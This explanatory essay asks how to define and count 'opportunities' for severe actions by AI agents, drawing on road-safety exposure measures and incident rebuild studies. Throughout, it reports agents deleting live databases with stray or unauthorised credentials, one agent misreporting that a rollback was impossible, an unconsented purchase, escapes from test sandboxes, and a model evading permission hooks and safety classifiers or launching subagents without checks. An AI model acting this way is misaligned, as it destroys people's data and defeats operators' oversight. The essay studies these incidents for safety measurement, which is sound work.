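# What counts as an opportunity for a severe action by an AI agent

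## What is an opportunity, and why does the definition matter?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reacts to the results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a mailbox, a link to a cloud provider or a shell (a command line for giving a computer direct instructions). *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes some common kinds of agent, including coding agents that run shell commands, personal assistants that send and delete mail, and wallet agents that sign money transfers. An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the end. Occasionally an episode contains a severe action, which is an action by the agent that does serious harm and is hard to undo, such as deleting live data or breaking into an outside system.

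On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should not affect customers. It ran into a problem with a credential (a password, key or saved sign-in that gives access to a system). According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent then found a key for Railway, the company's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage that turned out to hold the live database. A single command did this in nine seconds and also deleted the backups, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. Railway later restored the data, but in the meantime some rental firms had no records for customers arriving to pick up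 their cars.

An *opportunity* is the set of circumstances that makes a severe action possible. For example, an agent has an opportunity to destroy live data when a key that would let it do so is within its reach. *Propensity* is the probability that the agent takes the severe action, such as using the key, given an opportunity. The distinction matters because the two call for different fixes. An operator can reduce opportunity by keeping live keys off the test machine, while a model's developer can reduce propensity by training the model to stop and ask. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, points out that a single published rate does not show which fix is needed, since a high rate may come from an agent that keeps trying things outside its task, from an environment that lets those attempts take effect, or from both. In 20 of the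 22 public incidents that Bouke audited, the environment did let an out-of-scope action take effect.

Incident reports alone don't show how many opportunities agents had. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, raise the epidemiologist's objection that a list of harmful events yields no rate without a defined population at risk. PocketOS is one such event, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many other agents worked that month with a live key in a nearby file and did not use it.

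### Splitting the rate

Write O for the event that an episode contains an opportunity, under whatever definition one has picked. Then

P(harm) = P(O) × P(harm | O) + P(harm without O)

Here P(harm) is the share of episodes with a severe action, P(O) is the share with an opportunity, and P(harm | O) is the propensity. The last term is the share of episodes with a severe action but no opportunity under the definition.

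The equation holds for any definition of O. If O meant "the episode began on a Tuesday", the equation would still hold, but roughly six-sevenths of the harm would fall in the last term, which covers harm outside O. That term is zero only if the definition covers every route to the harm. Two trivial definitions meet this condition. If every episode counts as an opportunity, P(O) is 1 and the propensity equals the overall rate. If only the episodes that ended in harm count, the propensity is 1 and P(O) equals the overall rate. Useful definitions lie between these extremes, and the equation cannot be used to choose among them.

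Road-safety researchers have faced this problem for half a century. The oldest definition of risk in *Chapter 2. Definitions and Concepts*, a review from the US Federal Highway Administration, dates from 1973 and describes risk as the "conditional probability that an accident occurs given the opportunity for one". Most researchers accept something of that form, but they disagree about how to count opportunities. Some count pedestrians, while others count pedestrians multiplied by vehicles, streets crossed, hours walked or everyone in the census. Several have asked whether a pedestrian who crosses an empty road has been exposed to any risk at all. A similar question arises about whether an AI agent has an opportunity for a severe action when it has a shell but nothing valuable is connected to it.

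The definition of an opportunity can change a rate greatly. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?* (Mansouri, Moazzeni and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which an observer followed 25 nurses in Tehran through 525 doses of intravenous drugs. On 19 occasions, a nurse failed to shield a drug that needed protection from light during the infusion. The error rate is 3.6% over all 525 doses, but 50% over the 38 doses for which this mistake was possible.

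### One past, two forecasts

In an invented example, an operator has records of 1,000,000 episodes, and in 8 of them the agent took a severe action by destroying a live database. One analyst counts every episode in which the agent had shell access as an opportunity. Another counts only episodes in which the agent could reach a credential for a live database, all of which also had shell access. The agent then moves to a new deployment, also of 1,000,000 episodes, where shell access is equally common but people are more careless with credentials.

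| | Broad: shell access | Narrow: live-database credential within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities in the records | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| Severe actions in those episodes | 8 | 6 |
| Propensity | 2 in 100,000 | 0.3% |
| Severe actions outside the definition | 0 | 2 |
| Opportunities in the new deployment | 400,000 | 10,000 |
| Severe actions forecast there | 8 | about 32 |

Both sets of figures account for the past total exactly, so that total doesn't favour either analyst, but their forecasts differ. Under the broad definition, 0.4 × 0.00002 gives 8 severe actions per million episodes. Under the narrow one, 0.002 × 0.003 gives 6 per million, and the last term of the equation supplies the other 2. On the broad definition nothing relevant has changed, so the forecast is 8 again. On the narrow definition there are now 10,000 opportunities at 0.3% each, so the forecast is 30, plus about 2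 from the other routes if those stay as common as before.

The forecasts differ because the broad propensity averages two groups with very different rates. Of the 400,000 episodes with shell access, 398,000 had no credential in reach and produced 2 severe actions, or about 0.5 in 100,000. The other 2,000 had a credential in reach and produced 6, or 300 in 100,000, which is about 600 times as high. Credential episodes made up 0.5% of the shell episodes in the old deployment and make up 2.5% in the new one, which alone raises the average from 2 to 8 in 100,000. An analyst using the broad definition would conclude afterwards that the agent had become four times as prone to severe actions, when only its surroundings had changed.

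The narrow forecast's weakness is that it rests on only 6 events. A 95% interval around a count of 6 runs from about 2 to 13, so the forecast of 30 could be anything from 11 to 65. The broad forecast has a narrower interval, roughly 3 to 16, but it estimates the wrong number if the credential is what matters.

It also assumes that the propensity stays at 0.3% when opportunities become five times as common. This may well be false on the roads. *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure* (2015) proposes counting each event that could end in an accident as exposure, and defining risk as the proportion of those events that do. It predicts that risk normally falls as exposure rises, because road users learn. For agents, there is a little evidence that propensity stays steady. Jiang and Colditz gave 200 agents the same 18 tasks, to standardise the opportunities without prescribing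 the behaviour, and recorded "probing", such as opening things outside the task folder or trying something the environment blocks. Agents probed in 18% of tasks, and the odds of probing barely changed from one task to the next. Probing in a virtual workplace is much milder than wiping a database, so this is weak support for a steady propensity in severe cases.

OpenAI has tried this kind of forecasting on real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast. Such a forecast can be wrong because users bring different situations to the new model, or because the test setting differs from the real one. For GPT-5.4, the difference in setting caused more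 of the error. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, whereas with a perfect copy of the real setting the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. However, these were successive releases of one chat product, whose users presumably ask for much the same things each time. Situations would change more if an agent moved to a workplace with five times as many stray keys.

### What a good definition needs

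To support such forecasts, a definition has to cover most of the harms, leaving little in the last term. This is hard because the same loss can come about in unrelated ways. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a business called SaaStr. According to the incident report, the cause was a database shared between the agent's development work and the live site. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case offline, running the project's tests was enough to wipe the live records. An analyst who searched only for stray access keys would have missed this risk. In another of their rebuilds, agents entered a restricted area of an Australian government portal using a sign-in saved in the browser, which is a credential, but not one for a live database.

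The analyst must also be able to recognise an opportunity from records, nearly all of which come from episodes in which nothing went wrong. Shell access is easy to look up in an agent's settings, but a key in an unrelated file is harder to find. If the PocketOS agent had never opened that file, its action log might well have held no trace of the key, and only an inventory of the machine would have revealed it. Analysts are strongly tempted to define opportunities by what is easy to count. According to FHWA, most working definitions of exposure on the road rest on data that was already available or feasible to collect.

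The definition also affects how practical testing is. At a propensity of 2 in 100,000, a tester who gives an agent nothing more specific than a shell should expect to need 50,000 runs for each severe action. At a propensity of 0.3%, each severe action takes about 330 runs. If the definition specifies something a tester can build and remove, the experiment becomes practical and the tester can check whether that thing matters. Wang and colleagues ran each rebuilt incident with and without the hazard (the feature of the surroundings without which the harm could not occur), changing nothing else. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. In the Replit rebuild, the models wiped the live records in about half the runs, but in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database instead.

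Those percentages are not deployment rates, because every rebuild starts from a case that had already gone wrong once. Tests that researchers adjust until an agent misbehaves are an even worse guide to deployment rates. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments at the UK AI Security Institute. They typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions and changed the environments until some appeared. Partly for this reason, they study how the rate shifts when one feature changes and put little weight on its absolute level. A tester who wants to measure the absolute level has to recreate the opportunity as defined, without adjusting it afterwards.

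Whether an episode contains an opportunity should not depend on what the agent then chooses to do. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scenarios in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing harm, and sorted its responses into harm, refusal, and neither. The rate of harm is then the share of responses that reach either harm or refusal, multiplied by the share of those that are harmful. This split showed that, in the scenarios where the model worked as an agent, a low rate of harm came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and much less from refusal. But the first factor does not measure opportunity, because a response that passes the matter to a human counts as "neither". A very cautious model would therefore score low on that factor even if it had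 the same opportunities for harm as a reckless one. The credential definition avoids this problem because the key is within reach whether or not the agent looks for it.

Finally, a definition should group situations that are alike, which shell access failed to do. But a narrower definition is not always better. Bjørnskau and Ingebrigtsen (2015), writing about road traffic, grant that events which could end in an accident are in theory the best measure of exposure, but warn that this measure can control away the factors that create accidents. They conclude that distance travelled is often preferable. The same problem can arise with agents. Suppose an analyst counted only episodes in which an agent had a live key in view and an error message that deletion would clear. Careful and careless companies might then show the same propensity, and the difference between them, how often they leave keys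 where an agent can find them, would appear only in P(O). Publishing the propensity alone would hide the main reason their rates of severe action differ.

### One word, several senses

Published work on agents does not yet share a definition of opportunity, and the word is used for different things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, define affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that an AI system's environment makes available to it. They distinguish these from permissions, which are the system's authorisations to use them. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, use "opportunity" to mean an action that the agent could carry out but that its operator has not authorised. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists opportunity alongside means and motive, where it concerns whether an attempt could succeed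 given the safeguards. Järviniemi and colleagues apply the word to a whole test environment built to give a model the chance to misbehave.

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of opportunity from the fraud triangle, a criminological theory that fraud requires pressure, a perceived opportunity and a rationalisation. A perceived opportunity is an opening that someone could exploit for personal gain. It is doubtful that the PocketOS agent had one by that standard, since it was trying to clear an error in its task and stood to gain nothing else. Stix and colleagues would count the key in the unrelated file as an affordance from the start.

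## Which tools, permissions and credentials must be within reach?

If the PocketOS key counts as an affordance from the start, then opportunity depends on what the agent can access, regardless of what it noticed, wanted or tried. This is practical because anyone who controls a machine can check what is reachable from it before an episode begins. But what an agent can reach often differs from what its operator meant to provide. For example, an operator may give an agent a database tool without a password, but leave a working password in a folder unrelated to the agent's task.

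### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues divide an agent's circumstances into deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the system's intended use and the specific environment it runs in. A coding agent's deployment context might be fixing bugs at a small software firm, on a machine that also holds keys to the live site. Its affordances would include the shell, the network connection and those keys, while its permissions might only cover editing the code in one folder.

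Tools, permissions and credentials all lie outside the model, which is why Stix and colleagues chose them. They wanted policymakers to be able to limit loss of control now, and researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities and propensities would cause it, or at what level. An operator can list an agent's tools without settling those questions. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task needs it, then going through every action it would allow and the damage each could do. For permissions, they recommend the security principle of least privilege, which is to grant only what the task requires.

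Their definition of permissions covers two different restrictions. A database account can be read-only, so the software rejects any attempt to delete a record. Or the account can have full rights while the agent's instructions say to leave the records alone. Neither agent has permission to delete records, but the one with full rights still can. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, was also able to do something it wasn't permitted to do. OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything, but it made a purchase for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

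### The unsafe set

Ying and colleagues turn this difference into a formula. Let s be the state of the environment at some moment, including its files, accounts and connections. An action is executable in s if it would technically go through, and authorised in s if the operator's policy allows it. Then

unsafe(s) = executable(s) ∖ authorised(s)

The sign ∖ means removing from the first set everything that is also in the second. An opportunity exists when the unsafe set contains at least one action.

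Suppose a coding agent could run the tests, edit the code, restart the test server and delete the live database, and its operator has approved everything except the deletion. The deletion is then the only action in the unsafe set, so the agent has an opportunity. Removing the live database's key from the machine would end the opportunity, because the deletion would fail and so no longer be in the executable set. Forbidding the deletion in the agent's instructions would not end the opportunity, because the command would still work.

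The set can change during an episode. In their experiments, Ying and colleagues made the unsafe action available only after the agent had completed earlier steps of a legitimate task. They always left an approved way to finish, so an opportunity in their sense is never a forced choice. No agent lost control in the 600 runs where they kept the unsafe set empty, but their definitions guarantee that result, because no unauthorised action can take effect if every executable action is authorised.

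A drawback of the formula is that an operator can create or remove opportunities by rewriting the rules. If the operator in the example authorises the agent to do anything on the machine, the unsafe set becomes empty. The agent can still delete the live database, and is probably more likely to, but by this definition it no longer has an opportunity. Conversely, a company that forbids its agents to move meetings gives an opportunity to every agent with calendar access. Moving or cancelling a meeting is one of the 16 boundary-crossing actions in the experiments, alongside permanently purging records and giving someone a privileged role.

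### Granted access and reachable access

An agent may have a tool but lack the credential that the tool needs. Suppose an agent runs on a machine that has the cloud provider's command-line program installed but no key for the account. If the agent uses the program to delete storage, the request fails, even though a list of the agent's tools would include that program. To delete the data, the agent needs the program or a substitute, a network route to the provider, a credential with the right to delete, and live data to delete. An operator who removes any one of these blocks this method, but other methods may still work, so a missing credential does not prove safety.

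An agent can also have working access that nobody granted it, as with the PocketOS key. The deletion was executable as soon as the agent had a shell on that machine, even before it opened the file and saw the key, because a single shell command can read a key from a file and pass it to the provider without displaying it. Whether the agent knew where to look is a separate question.

A sign-in saved in a browser is even easier for an agent to use, because the browser presents it automatically when the agent opens the page. Agents used one to enter the Australian government portal in one of the rebuilds by Wang and colleagues. The original case involved an OpenAI agent and Medicare statistics, and it led to a government investigation in September 2026. In the rebuild, the agents entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs with the hazard and in none of the 30 runs without it. A list of the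 tools granted to the agents would have shown a web browser but not the saved sign-in.

Operators are sometimes wrong about what they have connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. An analyst who relied on the test's specification would have concluded that the models could not reach any real company.

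It is harder to say how broadly to interpret "technically". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a separate case that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. Several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then accessed the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The exploit worked, so in a literal sense it was executable before anyone had discovered it. If undiscovered flaws count as access, a sufficiently skilled agent has an opportunity in almost any test environment, and no inventory will reveal it. When counting opportunities, it seems better to include only credentials and connections that work as they stand. Harm from break-outs through unknown flaws then falls outside the definition and belongs in the last term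 of the equation.

### When the approved action does the damage

The Replit deletion of July 2025 fits the formula well if one looks only at the original event. Replit's coding agent was working for SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent also had a task that seemed to need a database change, and it held credentials for the live database. Nobody had attacked or tricked it. It later misreported what it had done, but Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The credentials made the deletion executable and the user's order made it unauthorised, so the unsafe set was not empty. Because the order was only an instruction, the agent could still run the commands, which would have failed if its credentials had been withdrawn.

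However, the shared database behind the deletion also lets the agent do the same damage without breaking a rule. In the offline rebuild, the agent's task is to fix a bug, and running the tests that wipe the live records is a normal part of that work. The code freeze still applies, but few people would read a ban on changes as a ban on running tests. Suppose the operator's policy lists "run the tests" as an approved action. The action that destroys the data is then both available to the agent and approved, so the subtraction removes it. If every other action available to the agent is also approved, the agent has no opportunity by this definition, even though it can wipe the live records.

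The formula still works if authorisation depends on the state of the environment, as Ying and colleagues write it, since an operator who approved the tests surely did not approve running them on customers' records. But the operator wrote no such exception, having no idea that the tests used the live database, so the analyst has to work out what the operator would have said. The main evidence is that the tests would destroy live data. In practice, the analyst is sorting actions by their effects, and the operator's actual policy contributes little. The experiments avoid this problem because Ying and colleagues specified a boundary for each task themselves, but few operators have written down anything as exact.

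Harm from approved actions may be common. Wang and colleagues examined 72 incidents with real-world harm, of which 62 had no attacker. In their account, the agents in those 62 did what the task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. At least one of the harmful actions was not authorised, since the 62 include the original Replit deletion, which broke a direct order. But if even a third of the 62 involved approved actions, a definition based on the unsafe set would leave out more than a quarter of the 72.

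### Defining an opportunity by its effect

The alternative is to ask what an executable action would do:

severe(s) = the actions in executable(s) whose effect, in state s, would be seriously harmful and hard to undo

An opportunity exists when this set contains at least one action. The state matters because it can make a routine command disastrous. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code once ran "terraform destroy", a command for taking down cloud infrastructure, and removed DataTalks.Club's live systems. The command would have been unremarkable on a disposable test copy. A definition of opportunity should therefore include the deployment context, which determines what a command affects.

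Ying and colleagues also refer to effects when they define loss of control, but they count any observable effect, however small. They say an agent loses control when it takes an unauthorised action, the action changes something observable in the environment, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An agent that wipes a live database by running approved tests has therefore not lost control, because it was authorised to run them. That definition is reasonable in a study of whether agents respect boundaries, but a rate of serious harm has to include the wiped database.

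| Situation | Has the operator granted a tool that can do severe harm? | Is there an action in the unsafe set? | Is there an action with a severe effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion tool installed, no working credential | Yes | No | No |
| No access granted, live key in a readable file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approved tests that would wipe the live database | Yes, though it looks harmless | No | Yes |
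| Agent authorised to do anything, live key at hand | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent able to move a meeting against the rules | No | Yes | No |

A definition based on effect needs a threshold of severity, and people set very different thresholds. Stix and colleagues take theirs from a US government assessment of threats to the whole nation. They class both the Replit deletion and the Operator purchase as "deviation", a category below loss of control, because the harm was limited and easy to contain. An analyst who adopted their threshold would not count the stray key at PocketOS either. A lower threshold makes more sense for the people whose data is at risk, but the analyst has to state it. Otherwise, two counts of opportunities may differ only because one includes deleted mailboxes.

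The physical effect is also not enough to identify a harm. In one of Ying and colleagues' scenarios, the harm is that the agent permanently purges records it has no authority to purge. If the owner of the records had asked for the purge, it would be part of the job. So the definition has to bring authorisation back in some form. Authorisation works better applied to the outcome than to the command, so that an effect counts as harmful unless the people who would bear the loss have knowingly accepted it. An owner who asks for old records to be purged has accepted their loss, but nobody at a company with a badly configured test suite has accepted the loss of its live data, even if they approved running the tests.

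Sometimes people other than the operator bear the loss. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the operator wanted the models to break into systems and believed the targets were simulated, but the models entered the systems of outside organisations that had not agreed to this. A policy written by the operator could have authorised every command the models ran.

All this makes more work for the analyst. To learn that approved tests would wipe a live database, someone has to trace where the test suite connects.

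### What recent figures use as a denominator

Laboratories seldom define an opportunity when they publish a rate, but the rate's denominator implies a definition. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it offers to vetted organisations, in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

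The 3.1% is a share of test scenarios. If every scenario left something outside the sandbox within reach, as the weakening suggests, then every scenario contained an opportunity in the sense of reachable access, and 3.1% is a propensity. Estimating the rate in real use would also require knowing how often real sandboxes have such gaps. In a hypothetical deployment where 0.2% of episodes have one, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 would cut the expected rate from 78 to about 6 per 100,000 episodes. If operators then trusted the new model enough to become careless, and the share of episodes with a gap rose to 2.5%, the rate would return to 78.

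The numerator reflects boundary crossings more than their effects. Using a file from outside the sandbox may do no damage. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Mythos 5.2 therefore probably did something severe in well under 3.1% of scenarios.

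The same system card also gives a rate with a much broader denominator. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (checks that run before an agent's action), sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also found very rare cases of the model launching subagents (agents working under it) with permission checks disabled. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), but most completions presumably involved no broken hook to work around. An episode can also contain many completions. If every episode had 200, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 2% of episodes. Comparing 0.01% with 3.1% therefore doesn't show that the model behaves hundreds of times better in real use than in tests.

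Anthropic came closer to counting reachable access when it searched for the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. This search found the original three incidents and a fourth that Anthropic had discovered in the meantime, but no others of similar severity. The resulting rate was about 1 in 120 million, some 2,500 times lower than the first, for nearly the same set of incidents.

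Even 141,000 is probably too large a denominator for estimating a propensity. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and many of the other transcripts may come from tests with no such connection. The first scan also missed a batch of transcripts from tests with internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic did not know at first which of its agents had been online, even though it was searching records of its own tests and had every reason to be thorough.

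## How can one test whether the harm was possible?

When the settings don't show what an agent could have done, an analyst can build a copy of its environment and try to cause the harm there. Under this existence test, an opportunity was present if some course of action open to the agent would have caused the harm. A course of action may take several commands, such as finding a key, reading it and then using it, so the test covers the whole episode, not just single commands that would cause the harm immediately.

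Computer scientists use the word policy for any rule that picks the next action. A language model is a policy, and so is a short script that always runs the same commands. Let E be the agent's environment, h the harm, and Π the set of policies open to the agent. Then

opportunity(E) = at least one policy in Π causes h in E

A single success proves that the harm was possible, even if it comes from a script instead of the agent under study. A failure is much weaker evidence that the harm was impossible, because the tester may have tried the wrong thing. The definition also doesn't specify which policies belong in Π.

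### Rebuilding an incident with and without its hazard

Wang and colleagues apply this test in ROGUE-AI, the system they used to rebuild incidents. ROGUE-AI first divides an incident report into a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm. In the Replit deletion, the task was the bug fix, the environment was the code repository under its freeze, the hazard was the shared database, the action was running the tests, and the harm was the loss of live records.

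An AI agent then writes the rebuild, and a model from another vendor reviews it. In the Replit rebuild, the user reports that a search for company executives is broken. According to the project's README file, the preview, test and live versions share one database. The test setup recreates the table of executives in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, a copy that lacks only the hazard, the same tests create their table in a temporary database. After each run, ordinary code checks the database for harm, since agents sometimes misreport what they did.

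Before testing any model, the system runs two scripts through every version. The reckless script must cause the harm in the version with the hazard and in none of the controls. The careful script must cause no harm in any version. Without the careful script, a rebuild could pass even if everything the agent might do led to harm, and its harm rate would not reflect the agent's choices. Two of the finished rebuilds come close to this because they contain a malicious mail server that copies every message, so any mail the agent sends counts as harm.

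A rebuild has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | In the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some policy causes the harm when the hazard is present | The reckless script wipes the live records |
| Harm needs the hazard | No policy causes the harm in the control | The reckless script leaves the live records intact |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Only the database that the tests use differs |
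| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task meets the hazard, with no stronger inducement than in the report | Running the tests is a normal way to check a fix |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for missing details | The code freeze and the shared database come from the report |

If the first three conditions hold, the rebuild gives an unbiased estimate of how much the hazard raises a model's rate of harm:

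τ = P(h | hazard put in) − P(h | hazard taken out)

Wang and colleagues write this with a symbol showing that the experimenter sets the hazard. This matters because companies that leave hazards in place may also choose worse models or write vaguer instructions, so a comparison between companies would mix the effects of the hazard, the model and the instructions. When no policy can cause the harm in the control, the second term is zero and τ is the propensity in that rebuild.

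One successful run of a script proves that the hazard is reachable, but no script can prove that harm is impossible without the hazard, because that claim covers every way an agent could act. In 6 of the 108 rebuilds, models caused harm in a control during the main runs, mostly in two shopping scenarios. In 7 of the rebuilds that reproduced their incident, no control passed the comparison of files, tools and prompts, so part of the measured difference may come from something other than the hazard.

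The natural path and fidelity conditions determine how far a result applies to the original incident. The natural path should not be part of the definition of opportunity, because the PocketOS agent could and did use the stray key even though most ways of doing its task would never have involved it.

### What the models did

The system produced 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents from 253 reports. Each of five models ran three times in each version. The harm rates given earlier ranged from 18% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna to 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it. The hazard's effect was statistically clear in 32 rebuilds. In another 23, some runs caused harm but too few to rule out chance, and in 51 no run did. The other two had no control.

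Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. But the models still differed sharply within the Replit rebuild, where GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the live records, either in the main runs or in 60 repeats. GPT-5.6-sol did so in none of 3 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 3, so most of the losses must have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Both models stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze.

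The reckless script shows that wiping was possible in the rebuild. Without the script, GPT-5.6-luna's perfect record could have meant that the rebuild was broken and nothing could be wiped. GPT-5.6-luna had the opportunity every time and did not take it, so its record of zero wipes reflects its propensity.

The script can't show that the harm was possible at SaaStr in July 2025 unless the rebuild matches the original, and nobody outside the companies can check the rebuild against their logs. To see how much the choice of builder matters, Wang and colleagues had a second model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. The overall rate of harm was almost the same, at 11 of 30 runs against 11 of 33. But the two versions matched on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases, so details that a report leaves open can determine whether a model does the damage.

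The code can also count harm that isn't severe, because a severe action has to be hard to undo. *Incident 1152*, the AI Incident Database's record of the Replit deletion, notes that the agent wrongly told the user a rollback was impossible, which delayed recovery. A check for missing rows right after the run counts the loss whether or not the data can be restored. To count severe actions, an analyst would have to include the backups in the rebuild and check whether they survive too.

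### What a zero result can show

If a model causes no harm in n runs, its true rate could still be above zero. The method that Wang and colleagues use, the Wilson interval, gives a simple upper limit in this case:

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

The constant is 1.96 squared, for 95% confidence. The limit is about 20% with 15 harmless runs, 11% with 30, and 6% with GPT-5.6-luna's 60 repeats. These limits are far above the rates that matter in deployment. Under the narrow definition in the earlier forecasting example, the propensity was 0.3%, and showing that a model is below that would take nearly 1,300 harmless runs.

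The 15 runs behind most of the zeros also pool five models, with three runs each. For any one model, three harmless runs only give an upper limit of 56% on the rate of harm. A model that caused the harm in 40% of runs would still cause none in three runs about one time in five.

When none of the five models caused harm, Wang and colleagues looked for the reason. In 23 of the 51 cases, an older or weaker model caused the harm with nothing else changed. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, repeated an agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency. Harm was possible in these cases, but current models don't cause it, or cause it too rarely to show up in 15 runs.

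Another 16 rebuilds reproduced the harm only after changes. Some lacked a detail of the original product, such as an interface that loads images in the agent's replies and so sends private data out without the user clicking anything. Three needed more turns, because the harm came at the end of a long chain of steps and the agents' limits ranged from 10 to 26 turns. An agent that has to stop after 10 turns has no opportunity to do something that takes 15. So Π should contain only policies that fit within the agent's limits on steps and time, and an operator who raises those limits may create opportunities without granting any new access.

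Twelve rebuilds never reproduced the harm. For seven of them, the report describes the destructive command but little of what led up to it. Three others come from safety evaluations in which an agent escaped its test environment, and the rebuilt tasks gave an agent no reason to try.

### Testing an ordinary episode

To count opportunities, an analyst also needs to test episodes in which nothing went wrong. This is possible if someone can restore the environment to an earlier point. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a way to do this in deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same results. The software repeats the recorded actions and checks that every observation matches the record exactly. It then replaces one action and lets the same agent continue from there, five times. For comparison, it also runs five continuations from the original action, because an agent may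 do better on a second try by chance.

*ReplayRCA* restores earlier points in a failed task to find the step at which it could have been rescued. An analyst could use the same method to restore a harmless episode, insert the destructive command, and see whether the data disappears. The agent wouldn't need to continue, because the test only checks whether the command works. The main obstacle is that real agents use outside services, which nobody can rewind, so the analyst would need a faithful copy of the cloud provider as well as of the machine.

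Having a language model read the log and judge what would have happened takes much less work than running the test. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises reliance on such judgements in research on why agents fail. It argues that to attribute an agent's behaviour to something in its history, researchers should restore the same state and continue the same agent with only that thing changed. The argument for running the test is at least as strong for opportunities, because the log may not mention a key that the agent never found.

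### Possible for whom?

The reckless script in the Replit rebuild takes no more skill than running a project's tests, which any coding agent can do. Other harms, such as breaking into a well-defended server, are harder. An expert's script may succeed at these where the model would fail, in which case it is unclear whether the model had an opportunity.

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, which she would have if she were standing at the service line with a racquet and ball. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, by van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, builds a logic for artificial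 agents on similar lines. It treats ability as internal to the agent and opportunity as external, often merely the absence of anything that would prevent the action. An action is a practical possibility for an agent only if the agent has both. In this sense, an empty court with a racquet and ball gives an opportunity to serve even to someone who has never played.

Taken literally, though, "some policy would succeed" counts so many actions as possible that it is useless as a definition. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz, 2020) describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. She can turn the dial to any number, including the right one, so in a weak sense she can open the safe. By the same reasoning, an agent with internet access could delete almost any password-protected database, because some script would type the right password.

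The remedy is to let the script use only information that the agent could get from its environment. The script may use the PocketOS key, because it can read the key from the file. It may not use a password stored nowhere within the agent's reach, because the tester would have to write the password into the script. This rule does not exclude undiscovered software flaws, since a skilled agent could find them by examining the system, so the earlier exclusion of such flaws still has to be stated separately.

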